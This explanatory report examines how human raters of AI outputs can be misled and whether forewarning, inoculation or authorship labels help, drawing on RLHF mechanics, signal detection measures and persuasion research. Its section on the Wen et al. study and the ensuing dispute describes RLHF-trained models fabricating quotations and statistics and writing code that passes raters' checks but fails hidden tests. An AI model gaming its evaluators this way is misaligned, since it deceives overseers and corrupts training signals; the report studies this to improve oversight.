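# Forewarning, inoculation and AI-authorship labels as defenses for people who judge AI outputs

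## Why persuasive wrong answers are a problem for human raters

AI developers rely on raters, people paid or asked to judge a system's outputs by scoring them or choosing the better of two. Developers use these judgments to compare models and to train them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model to produce more of what raters approve of. RLHF depends on raters being able to tell good work from bad. But a fluent, well-argued wrong answer can lead to a false approval, in which a rater accepts a wrong output as right.

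Researchers who study persuasion, misinformation and AI disclosure have worked on three defenses that might help raters. Forewarning means telling people, before they see a message, that someone will try to persuade them or what the message will argue. Inoculation means exposing people to a weakened form of a persuasive attack, along with its refutation, so that they resist the full attack later. Labeling AI authorship means telling readers that an AI wrote a text or is their chat partner, without telling them anything about its purpose or accuracy. Whether any of these would help depends on how raters make mistakes and on what developers do with the ratings.

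### How approval becomes a training signal

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, divides RLHF into three parts: collecting human preferences, training a reward model on them, and optimizing the language model against that reward model. In the first, the language model writes two responses to a prompt and a rater picks the better one. The technique predates chatbots; according to the textbook, Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 on Atari games and simulated robots, where people compared short stretches of behavior.

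People are too slow and too expensive to judge every output during training, so developers build a substitute. A reward model is a separate model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, and developers fit it to the choices raters have already made. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the usual recipe, which goes back to a 1952 formula by Bradley and Terry for paired comparisons:

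P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, r is the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' recorded choices as well as possible. The language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much from its starting version.

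The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. If raters tend to pick a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, the reward model will assign higher scores to whatever the confident answers have in common. Careless mistakes by individual raters partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a weakness that most raters share remains, and the reward model learns it as if it were a preference. The standard reward model also returns a single number that doesn't show how uncertain the human judgment was. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), another textbook, accordingly describes human judgment as "an indirect metric for the target reward".

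Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three rewards in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The oracle reward reflects what the developer really wants, such as a correct program, and establishing it usually takes experts with no time limit. The human reward is the verdict of an ordinary rater with limited time. The training reward is an automatic imitation of that verdict. Because the model is trained only on the training reward, it can gain reward by becoming correct or by becoming convincing, and the training reward may not distinguish the two. Researchers call it reward hacking when the training reward rises without the improvement it was supposed to measure.

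### How persuasive AI is now

Current AI systems are more persuasive than skilled humans in text conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI moved people's views on UK policy 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, and was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising charity donations. Most of the effect on opinions had gone when the team asked again five to ten months later. AI's lead over humans looks recent. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled seven studies of older models and found practically no difference between AI and human persuaders.

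Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. For anyone who depends on human judgment, this matters more than the size of the lead. Persuasion was more closely related to the number of checkable claims in a conversation than to the number of accurate ones. An AI with no limits on length or speed made about 37 checkable claims per conversation on average. However, these participants were discussing policy with a stranger, and nobody had asked them to check anything. A rater with the source text on screen and a bonus for a correct verdict might do much better.

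### False approvals before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues put raters in roughly that position to test whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at winning approval for wrong answers. They called this effect "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended") to distinguish it from deception that researchers deliberately prompt or train a model to produce.

The team used two tasks. The first was QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The second was APPS, a set of algorithmic programming problems. The model had to write a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (small automatic checks, averaging 34 per problem).

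For QuALITY, the team trained against two reward models. They fitted the task-specific one to earlier evaluators' judgments of answers and arguments, and the general one to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers. APPS had too few human ratings for a reward model, so the team watched how programmers checked code, saw that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) nearly as well as human verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The models being trained had about seven billion parameters, which is small by present standards.

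The evaluators were screened and earned more money for correct verdicts. For QuALITY, the team hired mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students through the freelancing site Upwork. It kept 35 of 45 after a practice round that removed people with very low accuracy, particularly those who agreed blindly with the model. For APPS, it kept 10 of 20 computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python. Evaluators had 3 minutes for a QuALITY question, with the passage in front of them, and 10 minutes for a program, which they could run on their own tests. Each evaluator stated a confidence from 0% to 100% that the output was right. Only a confidence above 50% counted as approval, so "not sure" counted as a rejection.

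| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | False approvals, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The false-approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in the mix of right and wrong answers cannot explain the rise. The evaluators' 58.5% error rate in the first row is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing between two options.

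Evaluators made more errors after RLHF even though they spent at least as much time checking. On QuALITY they used their full three minutes in both conditions, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF than before, so a few gullible people did not drive the averages. Evaluators were also more often confident that wrong answers were right. On QuALITY they more often marked them right with 100% confidence, while on APPS the increase was mostly at 75% confidence, perhaps because programmers hesitate to call any program free of bugs.

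The evaluators' written reasons suggest how the outputs persuaded them. On QuALITY, the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the invented evidence was often irrelevant or nonsensical before RLHF and plausible afterward. On a question about open-access publishing, the trained model fabricated a quotation full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer. It argued consistently for one option, whereas the earlier model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. The trained model's errors in causal reasoning were also harder to spot.

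The programs changed in a similar way. Wrong programs written before RLHF typically failed the first test an evaluator tried, while those written after it could pass every test the evaluator tried. In one case, the later program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The earlier program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, yet the evaluator found its mistake at once. The later programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators stopped trying to read them and relied on testing instead. These programs also had fewer of the obvious edge-case errors that experienced programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

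Wen and colleagues also trained with the oracle reward, which rewarded only correct answers. Correctness rose, and false approvals increased far less than they had under the imperfect reward. On QuALITY, the arguments became unconvincing enough that many evaluators chose "not sure". This is the study's best evidence that the flawed training reward was responsible, rather than RLHF itself.

### The dispute over the QuALITY result

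Researchers later disagreed about how flawed the signal was and whether an ordinary developer would have used it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on the experiment and reran its code, as they describe in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). Their version of the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time. Looking for the cause, they found two problems in the QuALITY setup.

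One problem was that the code cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens to a few hundred before the model under training saw it. Chandna and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether the shortened text still contained enough information to answer the question, and it judged that 86% to 88% of examples did not. A model trained this way can seldom work out the right answer, so it can improve little except its arguments. The other problem was that the reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but never the story. It could not check the argument against the text and could only score how good the argument sounded.

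They then corrected the run that used the general reward model by giving both models the full story, switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and having the model reason before it answered. Accuracy now rose along with reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it at around 50%. A training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%, so the starting point is uncertain, but the gain is large either way.

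In a second run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the reasoning step but removed the full stories again. Accuracy stayed near chance, as they had expected, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing stories therefore explain why the model failed to become more accurate, but they cannot fully explain the reward hacking, although Chandna and colleagues claim at one point that they do. The older model or the older prompt must have contributed, but the critics lacked the computing power to find out which.

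The critique is weaker on the other two settings. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the task-specific version of QuALITY, though its reward model also lacked the story. On APPS, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have rewarded dense code for reasons unrelated to the raters. They did not rerun the APPS training with these problems fixed, and they did not repeat the human study in any setting. They agree that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in production systems trained on user feedback. They question how much the incentive affects standard RLHF with hired raters, and think the published effect sizes are probably much inflated.

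Wen and co-authors replied that both features were realistic. They said that common software for this kind of training truncates long inputs, and that leading laboratories may be able to afford long texts but many other companies cannot. They had deliberately left the story out of the reward model's input to imitate a person who has no time to check a long document, and they cited earlier experiments in which judges had not seen the full text either. They agreed that intention is a matter of degree but maintained that the misleading behavior was unintended.

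The reply's point about time pressure has some force, since nobody reads several thousand words carefully in three minutes. But a hurried rater with the passage on screen can still look up a quotation, which the reward model could not do without the story. According to the critics, judges in the earlier experiments had other aids for checking an argument. The original paper did not discuss the choice to leave the story out. An appendix table omits the story from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the inputs of the model being trained, which did receive part of it, so a reader could hardly have noticed that the reward model lacked the story.

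The dispute is about how a model comes to argue persuasively for wrong answers, and much less about how people respond when it does. Whatever the cause, trained and paid evaluators with the passage in front of them approved about two thirds of the wrong answers. Nobody has challenged that measurement, and it is the relevant one for defenses that work on the rater. No one has shown the corrected model's answers to human evaluators, so it is unknown whether false approvals would rise at all after RLHF with the stories restored.

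### Assertive wording

An assertive tone can be enough to get a wrong answer approved, even without invented statistics. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) showed this with the models of that time. The researchers added hidden instructions that made the same models answer either cautiously or assertively, and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. They also annotated a subset themselves to estimate the true error rate. In cautious answers, the crowdworkers reported factual errors in 7.1% of cases and the researchers in 12.5%. In assertive answers, the crowdworkers reported them in 2.2% of cases and the researchers in 24.6%. So the crowdworkers reported fewer errors in the answers that had more, even though their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

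The researchers were not neutral experts, and their subset was small. Still, the gap is wide, and it also appears in the overall scores, where ratings of quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues could not say which caused the other. They also saw signs that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models of equal rated quality, but the models differed in many other ways, and they called the evidence preliminary.

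In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read a model's step-by-step reasoning, some of which contained errors. Confident wording lowered their odds of noticing an error by about 40%, but it had no detectable effect on how much they agreed with or trusted the answer. A developer who measured only agreement and trust would have missed the drop in error detection.

Hedged wording can help people reject an AI's wrong answers, but it can also make them reject correct ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment with people who worked on a task with an AI, as users and not as raters for training. When the researchers placed hedges on exactly those turns where the AI was wrong, acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. But placing hedges this way requires knowing in advance which turns are wrong.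 When the hedges instead followed the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty, about a third of them fell on correct turns, and acceptance of those turns dropped from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of the hedged wrong turns dropped only from 57% to 41%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in this experiment. The hedges made people more reluctant to accept the marked turns, whether correct or wrong, rather than better at telling them apart.

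## How to tell better judgment from more distrust

A rater can approve fewer wrong answers by recognizing more of them or by approving fewer answers overall. Anyone who counted only false approvals would call either change a success. The hedges in the experiment just described mostly made people more reluctant to approve answers, and a warning might do the same. Researchers who test warnings, labels and inoculation report several outcomes, only some of which distinguish good judgment from distrust.

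### Outcomes that experiments report

Studies of persuasion usually measure attitude change, either by asking people how strongly they agree with a position before and after a message, or by comparing people who received the message with people who did not. If a warning halves the change, it has helped people resist the message, which is good judgment only if the message was wrong. Suppose an AI correctly argues that a program contains a bug, and a warned rater still believes that the program works. The warning has reduced attitude change and caused an error. Hackenburg and colleagues could not have counted such errors in the conversations about UK policy they studied, because most policy questions have no established correct answer.

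Attitude change is easier to interpret when researchers know that every message is misleading. Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, used 20 real pieces of climate disinformation from Twitter in an experiment with 6,816 participants. Some participants first read one of six short texts meant to protect them, such as a reminder to judge information by its accuracy. The team then measured feelings about climate action, beliefs about climate change, the ability to sort true statements from false ones, and behavior in a task with real environmental consequences. The disinformation affected feelings more than twice as much as the ability to sort statements (standardized effects of 0.33 and 0.14), so a result on one outcome is a poor guide to another. Five of the six texts made people report being more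 motivated to resist persuasion, but the team found almost no protection on any outcome.

Studies of misinformation often ask people to rate only false claims. As Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, this design confuses good judgment with general disbelief, because a person who believed nothing would get a perfect score. In *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements*, participants correctly identified 79.2% of false news items but only 47.2% of true ones. The first figure alone would have made them look like good judges, though both figures are rough because the test had only two false items and four true ones. Interventions can also increase general disbelief. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checking, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127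 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, and found the trade-off stated in their title, *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*.

Guay and colleagues recommend showing people both true and false items and calculating what this report calls the discernment gap:

discernment gap = mean rating of true items − mean rating of false items

If a warning lowers the mean ratings of true and false items by one point each, the gap between them stays the same. If it lowers only the ratings of false items, the gap grows. It helps to report the two means separately, because an intervention that makes people believe more of everything can produce the same gap as one that makes them believe less of everything.

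### Discernment and response bias

With signal detection theory, researchers can measure discernment and distrust separately. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* traces the theory to studies of radar operators in the Second World War, who had to decide whether a blip was a plane or static. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying it to people who check AI outputs.

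The theory starts from the idea that each answer gives a rater some impression of being correct. Right answers make a stronger impression on average, but some wrong answers are convincing and some right ones look doubtful, so the two sets of impressions form overlapping bell curves. The rater accepts every answer whose impression is above some threshold. Let H be the share of right answers that the rater accepts and F the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, give the standard formulas:

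d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. The first measure, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two curves. It is 0 when a rater accepts wrong answers as often as right ones and grows as discernment improves. The second measure, c, describes response bias. It is 0 when the threshold lies midway between the two averages, positive when the rater leans toward rejecting, and negative when the rater leans toward accepting. Some researchers treat the false item as the thing to detect, which reverses the sign of c, so a negative value in their papers means distrust.

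Suppose a rater judges 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Without a warning, the rater accepts 80 of the right answers and 50 of the wrong ones, so d' = z(0.80) − z(0.50) = 0.84 − 0 = 0.84. The table compares this rater with two others whom a warning has changed, making one more distrustful and the other more discerning.

| Rater | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d' | c |
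|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarned | 80 | 50 | 65% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| More distrustful | 63 | 31 | 66% | 0.83 | +0.08 |
| More discerning | 80 | 31 | about 75% | 1.34 | −0.17 |

Both warnings prevent 19 false approvals. The distrustful rater also rejects 17 more right answers, so accuracy hardly changes, and d' is the same apart from rounding to whole answers. The discerning rater still approves 80 right answers. Yet c rises in the last row too, even though this rater is no harsher on right answers, because the wrong answers now seem less convincing to this rater, which moves the midpoint from which c is measured. A rise in c therefore doesn't prove that a warning has only added distrust, so H and F should be checked too.

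The hedges in the previous section's experiment look worse under the same formulas. For the turns hedged according to the AI's own uncertainty, the acceptance rates correspond to a d' of about 0.95 without hedges and 0.20 with them. This calculation is rough because it pools everyone's decisions and the drop in acceptance of wrong turns was statistically uncertain. But it suggests that the hedges may have made people worse at telling correct turns from wrong ones, as well as more reluctant to accept either.

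People can also be more reluctant and less accurate at the same time without any intervention. *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions* (Gawronski, Nahon and Ng) describes an experiment in which American Democrats and Republicans either judged whether political information was true or decided whether they would share it. People had a much higher threshold for sharing information than for judging it true. But they distinguished true from false well when judging truth, and no better than chance when deciding what to share.

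The experiment also showed that people set a lower threshold for accepting claims that fitted their politics, a tendency known as myside bias. A single value of c can hide this bias, since someone might become more suspicious only of claims from the opposing side. Gawronski and colleagues therefore recommend testing people on true and false claims from both sides.

Skeptical people are not necessarily more cautious either. Puebla and colleagues asked 634 people at Chilean universities, nearly all of them students, to judge COVID-19 headlines, and measured their "naïve skepticism", a habit of dismissing science, government and the official press without weighing the evidence. People who scored higher on it accepted more false headlines and had a lower d'. This result doesn't show what a general warning would do, because it is a correlation and these people distrusted particular sources.

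### Why rating gaps and signal detection can disagree

The discernment gap depends partly on how people use a rating scale. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, give an example from university marking. When Higham moved from Canada to Britain, he had to lower his average essay mark from about 70% to about 62% to match local practice, although his opinion of the essays had not changed. A warned rater might likewise give lower scores without getting better at telling which answers are wrong.

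Such a change can alter the gap between the means because it need not lower both equally. The threshold can pass through a thick part of one bell curve and a thin part of the other. In the example above, the difference between H and F rises from 30 to 32 percentage points when the rater becomes more distrustful but no more discerning.

With longer scales the distortion can be much larger. Higham and colleagues modeled people rating true and fake news from 1 to 7. They held discernment constant by keeping the bell curves for true and fake news exactly one standard deviation apart. When the modeled people used the whole scale, the gap between average ratings for true and fake news was 0.997 points. When they demanded more evidence before giving high ratings, it was 1.184. When they kept a neutral threshold but gave mostly 1s and 7s, it was 2.180, more than double the first figure.

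They recommend AUC instead, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true item receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Only the order of the ratings matters, so a rater who lowers every score by one point keeps the same AUC, unless different scores become tied at the bottom of the scale.

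To draw the curve, researchers first count only ratings of 7 as acceptance and calculate H and F. They then count both 6s and 7s, and continue down the scale, plotting H against F each time. Becoming more distrustful moves a rater to a different point on the same curve, while a more discerning rater has a higher curve. In Higham and colleagues' three modeled cases, AUC varied by only 0.019. For the raters in the table, a d' of 0.84 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.72 and a d' of 1.34 to about 0.83, if the two bell curves are equally wide.

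d' itself depends on that proviso. If wrong answers vary more than right ones, with some absurd and others expertly argued, d' can change when only the threshold has moved. A single set of accept-or-reject verdicts gives one point on the curve, which isn't enough to check whether the spread differs. Graded judgments, such as the confidence ratings from 0% to 100% that Wen and colleagues collected, give several points, so researchers can calculate AUC.

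Studies with few items have a further problem with d', because z is infinite when a rater accepts all or none of the items in a category. The usual correction replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of items in that category. This changes 0% to 0.5% with 100 wrong answers, but to 25% with two.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion, as it has in a dispute over games that teach people to spot misinformation. *Beyond Belief* (2026) found that several kinds of message, including one unrelated to the claims being judged, made the small language model Llama 3.1 8B more inclined to reject claims with almost no change in discernment. They raised c, which measures the tendency to reject, by 0.28 to 0.33, while AUC, which measures discernment, changed by less than 0.005. In another model, Gemma 2, a simple forewarning raised AUC by 0.061, so warnings did not only add distrust.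 Neither result shows how people would respond.

### When distrust is still worth having

More distrust can be useful even without better discernment if approving wrong answers does more harm than rejecting right ones. The plain discernment gap gives the two errors equal weight. Guay and colleagues ask researchers to state that weighting, or to choose other weights before they run the experiment.

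Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, set out a formula for the expected value of placing a threshold at any given point. If correct verdicts cost nothing, it reduces to:

expected cost per answer = p × (1 − H) × M + (1 − p) × F × A

Here p is the share of answers that are right, M is the loss from rejecting a right answer, and A is the loss from approving a wrong one. In the 100-and-100 example, p is one half. The distrustful rater rejects 17 more right answers than the unwarned rater and approves 19 fewer wrong ones, so distrust reduces the total loss if A is more than about 0.9 times M. If M is one unit and A is five, the total loss is 270 units for the unwarned rater, 192 for the distrustful rater, and 175 for the discerning rater. Distrust alone then achieves about four fifths of the reduction that better discernment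 would.

Extra distrust does more harm when most answers are right. Suppose the same raters judge 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The distrustful rater now rejects 153 more right answers to avoid the same 19 false approvals, and accuracy falls from 77% to about 64%. The extra distrust is worthwhile only if a false approval is more than eight times as bad as rejecting a right answer. An experiment with equal numbers of right and wrong answers can therefore make a warning look much more useful than it would be with a model that is usually correct.

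Minimizing this weighted error can also lead to an absurd policy when raters discern poorly. If right and wrong answers are equally common, d' is 0.84, and a false approval counts five times as much as a false rejection, the best threshold by this measure would accept only about 7 of every 100 right answers and 1 of every 100 wrong ones. A rater using it would make few false approvals but would tell the developer almost nothing about which answers were good.

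A developer may be able to set a stricter threshold without making raters more suspicious. If raters give graded confidence, the developer can count an answer as approved only above 75% instead of 50%. A 75% cutoff would still have let through the wrong QuALITY answers that Wen and colleagues' evaluators marked right with 100% confidence, and those cases call for better discernment. The developer could also tell raters which errors are more serious, but Lynn and colleagues report that people do not easily adjust their thresholds to the actual harms and benefits. When raters choose the better of two answers, being equally suspicious of both may not change their choice.

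## Forewarning people of a persuasion attempt

A developer could easily add a one-sentence warning about persuasion to raters' instructions. Psychologists have tested such warnings since the early 1960s, often on students who then read or heard an argument against something they believed. The experiments measured attitude change, so they show whether people resisted a message but not whether they were right to resist it.

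### Two kinds of warning

A warning of topic and position tells people what a message will argue, for instance that their university should raise its fees. A warning of persuasive intent tells them that someone is trying to change their minds, and may not mention the topic. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) gives the example "This message is designed to induce you to change your attitudes". Many experimenters combine both in one warning.

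The two kinds of warning let people prepare differently. A rater who hears that the next answer will defend a program as free of bugs can start thinking about where bugs might be, while one who hears only that the answer aims to persuade has nothing specific to think about yet. Hass and Grady (1975), in *Temporal delay, type of forewarning, and resistance to influence*, gave people one of these warnings or told them only the topic, either 10 minutes before a message or just before it began. As they had predicted, the warning of intent made the message less persuasive, so people can resist without knowing what position they will hear.

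### How a warning could produce resistance

One explanation is counterarguing, or thinking of objections to a message. A student who expects an argument for higher fees might recall that the last increase paid for nothing useful. To counterargue before the message arrives, people need some time and must know what position it will take. Either kind of warning can prompt counterarguing once the message has begun. Valli and Nai (2022) note that counterarguing works best when people are motivated and able to think about the message.

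People can also bolster their own view by going over their reasons for it without answering the other side. The student might remember how hard it was to pay last year's fees. In both cases the warning makes people think more, but mostly to defend the position they already hold. A rater who searches for faults in this one-sided way may find more real errors, but may also find excuses to reject a correct answer.

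A third explanation, reactance, involves much less thought about the topic. According to Brehm's 1966 theory, people value their freedom to hold whatever opinion they like, and when someone openly tries to change their opinion, they reject the message to reassert that freedom. An intent warning should provoke this reaction most strongly. In an experiment by Fukada (1986), described by Wood and Quinn, people who had received such a warning were more concerned about having their opinions manipulated.

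Petty and Cacioppo (1979), in *Effects of Forwarning of Persuasive Intent and Involvement on Cognitive Responses*, tested a prediction from reactance theory on undergraduates. They warned some students that the message was intended to persuade them, and varied whether its topic affected them directly or only indirectly. The warning reduced persuasion and favorable thoughts and increased counterarguments, and these effects were larger when the topic affected the students directly. The result fits reactance but also fits counterarguing, since the students who resisted also produced more counterarguments.

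*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994), developed for advertising and sales, proposes that people form beliefs over time about what persuaders want, which tactics they use, how well those tactics work and whether they are fair. People also learn ways to cope with these tactics. A shopper who hears that an offer ends tonight may recognize a tactic for preventing comparison, and compare prices anyway. A warning could remind people of this knowledge when they need it.

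In this model, people can cope with a persuasion attempt without resisting it. Friestad and Wright describe people using a sales attempt to refine their opinions of both the product and the seller, so the shopper might compare prices and then buy. This makes the model more promising for raters than the other explanations, because knowing a tactic could help them separate it from the evidence. But making that separation takes mental effort. The study notes *Persuasion and attitude change* cite Campbell and Kirmani (2000), who found that people's inferences about a persuader's motives depend on how easily those motives come to mind and how much mental capacity people have to spare. A rater struggling to follow a long proof may have little capacity left to consider why its author chose a particular phrase.

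### Petty and Cacioppo's experiments on thinking ahead

In two experiments from 1977, Petty and Cacioppo examined what people think between a warning and a message. They warned people in writing of the topic and position of an appeal from an expert source, then asked them to list their thoughts before the appeal arrived. The lists contained thoughts that opposed the appeal and supported the person's own view, so people who expect an unwelcome argument on a subject that matters to them use the interval to prepare.

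Wood and Quinn compared the attitudes of people who received a warning, listed their thoughts and then received the message with those of people who received neither warning nor message. They calculated d, the difference between the two groups' average attitudes divided by the standard deviation. A negative d means that the warned group was further from the message's position. In the first experiment, d was −0.74 (80 warned people and 40 controls), and in the second it was −0.75 (30 warned people and 15 controls).

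These effects are large. The warned people were less favorable to the message's position than people who had never heard the message, so they had moved away from it, which psychologists call a boomerang effect. However, the warned people had also written down their thoughts, so a warning alone might have had a smaller effect. The second experiment was also small, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.39 to −0.11.

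The first experiment also varied the time between warning and message. Wood and Quinn pooled it with two other experiments that varied this delay, one of them by Hass and Grady. All three used topics that mattered to the participants, such as limits on teenage driving for high school students or new final examinations for college students. Participants resisted the message more after a delay of 2 to 10 minutes than after no delay, by 0.34 standard deviations. This supports the idea that people use the time to build a defense. Delay made no reliable difference in the wider set of studies, though, perhaps because people with little interest in a topic do not use the delay to think about it.

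### What the pooled experiments found

Wood and Quinn ran two meta-analyses, which combine the results of separate experiments and weight the more precise ones more heavily. One covered attitudes measured after the warning but before the message, and the other covered attitudes measured after the message. In both, the message opposed what people believed, and the warning came no more than 15 minutes before it. In the table, d is positive when warned people were closer to the message's position than unwarned people, and negative when they were further away. The number of experiments is in brackets.

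| Condition | d before the message | d after the message |
|---|---|---|
| Main set of experiments | +0.37 (20) | −0.38 (17) |
| Topic matters to people's own immediate outcomes | −0.31 (3) | −0.92 (6) |
| Topic matters less | +0.07 (3) | −0.01 (6) |
| People listed their thoughts after the warning | −0.02 (4) | −0.64 (3) |
| A task distracted people after the warning | +0.60 (2) | +0.20 (3) |

After the message, warned people were less persuaded than unwarned people in 14 of the 17 main experiments. The effect size was d = −0.38, which means the average warned person was less persuaded than about 65% of unwarned people. The message still had some effect on warned people. In seven experiments with a control group that received neither warning nor message, the warned group ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message's position than the control group. Fukada's warned participants,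 for example, were 0.54 standard deviations less persuaded than unwarned ones but still 0.85 closer to the message's position than people who had not received the message.

Warnings of intent alone (−0.45), of topic and position alone (−0.42), and of all three together (−0.39) worked about equally well. Wood and Quinn take this as evidence against reactance, because reactance should make people resist most when a warning announces an attempt to change their minds. This evidence is fairly weak because few of the original experimenters measured how the warning made people feel. The effect of distraction is more informative. People who did another task between the warning and the message showed no significant resistance, which suggests that resistance normally depends on thinking and is not automatic.

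The effect of warnings depended most on how much the topic affected people personally. In experiments that varied this, warnings had a strong effect on topics with immediate consequences for the participants and practically none on other topics. The exact size of this difference is uncertain. Chen and colleagues (1992) found effects larger than two standard deviations in two experiments, but with groups of only 10 and 20 people, and other researchers found more resistance on the less important topic in a third experiment. The difference is smaller without Chen and colleagues' experiments, with averages of about −0.6 for topics with immediate consequences and −0.1 for other topics, by a recalculation from the published figures.

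This is discouraging for raters, because the answer to a stranger's question about tax law or a sorting algorithm rarely affects their own lives. A bonus for correct verdicts gives raters a stake in the outcome, but it rewards them for being right, whereas the students in these experiments wanted to avoid higher bus fares or an extra examination. The meta-analyses don't show whether a warning combined with such a bonus would help.

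Wood and Quinn also found no significant difference in the effect of warnings between messages with strong arguments and messages with weak ones. If warnings improved discernment, one would expect them to reduce agreement with weak arguments more than with strong ones. The comparison was between a few different experiments, so it could easily have missed such a pattern. Still, the average reduction of 0.38 gives no reason to think that people became better judges of arguments.

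### Why people sometimes agree in advance

Before the message arrived, however, people who knew that someone was about to argue against their view moved toward that person's position by an average of 0.37 standard deviations.

Wood and Quinn explain this as a way of protecting self-esteem, an idea they take from McGuire and Millman (1965). People who expect to be persuaded can avoid feeling gullible by moving slightly toward the message beforehand, because they can then see themselves as having already partly agreed. Consistent with this, people shifted most when they had reason to expect that the message would persuade them. The shift was 0.71 when the warning described the source as an expert and practically zero when the source was a peer. Among messages described as highly persuasive, the shift was 0.88 when people heard that earlier audiences had found the message convincing and 0.34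 when only the experimenter said so.

People might move to the middle of the scale to look open-minded, or because they reason that an expert who disagrees with them is probably right. If they wanted to look open-minded, knowing the topic would be enough to make them shift, but warnings that gave the topic without the position had no significant effect (0.11, from three experiments). People also shifted more when they expected to answer privately than when they expected to discuss or defend their views, the opposite of what we would expect if they were trying to impress others.

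People's new opinions mostly did not last once they stopped expecting the message, as they should have if people had simply learned something from the expert's disagreement. In seven experiments, the researchers told some participants that the message had been canceled, and the difference between warned and unwarned people shrank to 0.08. Two studies, one of which was also among those seven, included people who knew about the message but never expected to receive it, and their attitudes did not change significantly either. These results favor the self-esteem explanation, although Wood and Quinn, like the original experimenters, had to infer people's motives from the pattern of results.

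The role of unimportant topics is less certain than the average shift. Eighteen experiments used topics of little personal importance and found an average shift of 0.41 toward the message, while a single experiment on an important topic found a shift of 0.27 away from it. But in the three experiments that varied importance directly, the shift on less important topics was only 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in two of those three had listed their thoughts, which tends to reduce agreement. The reliable finding is that people resisted in advance when the topic mattered to them.

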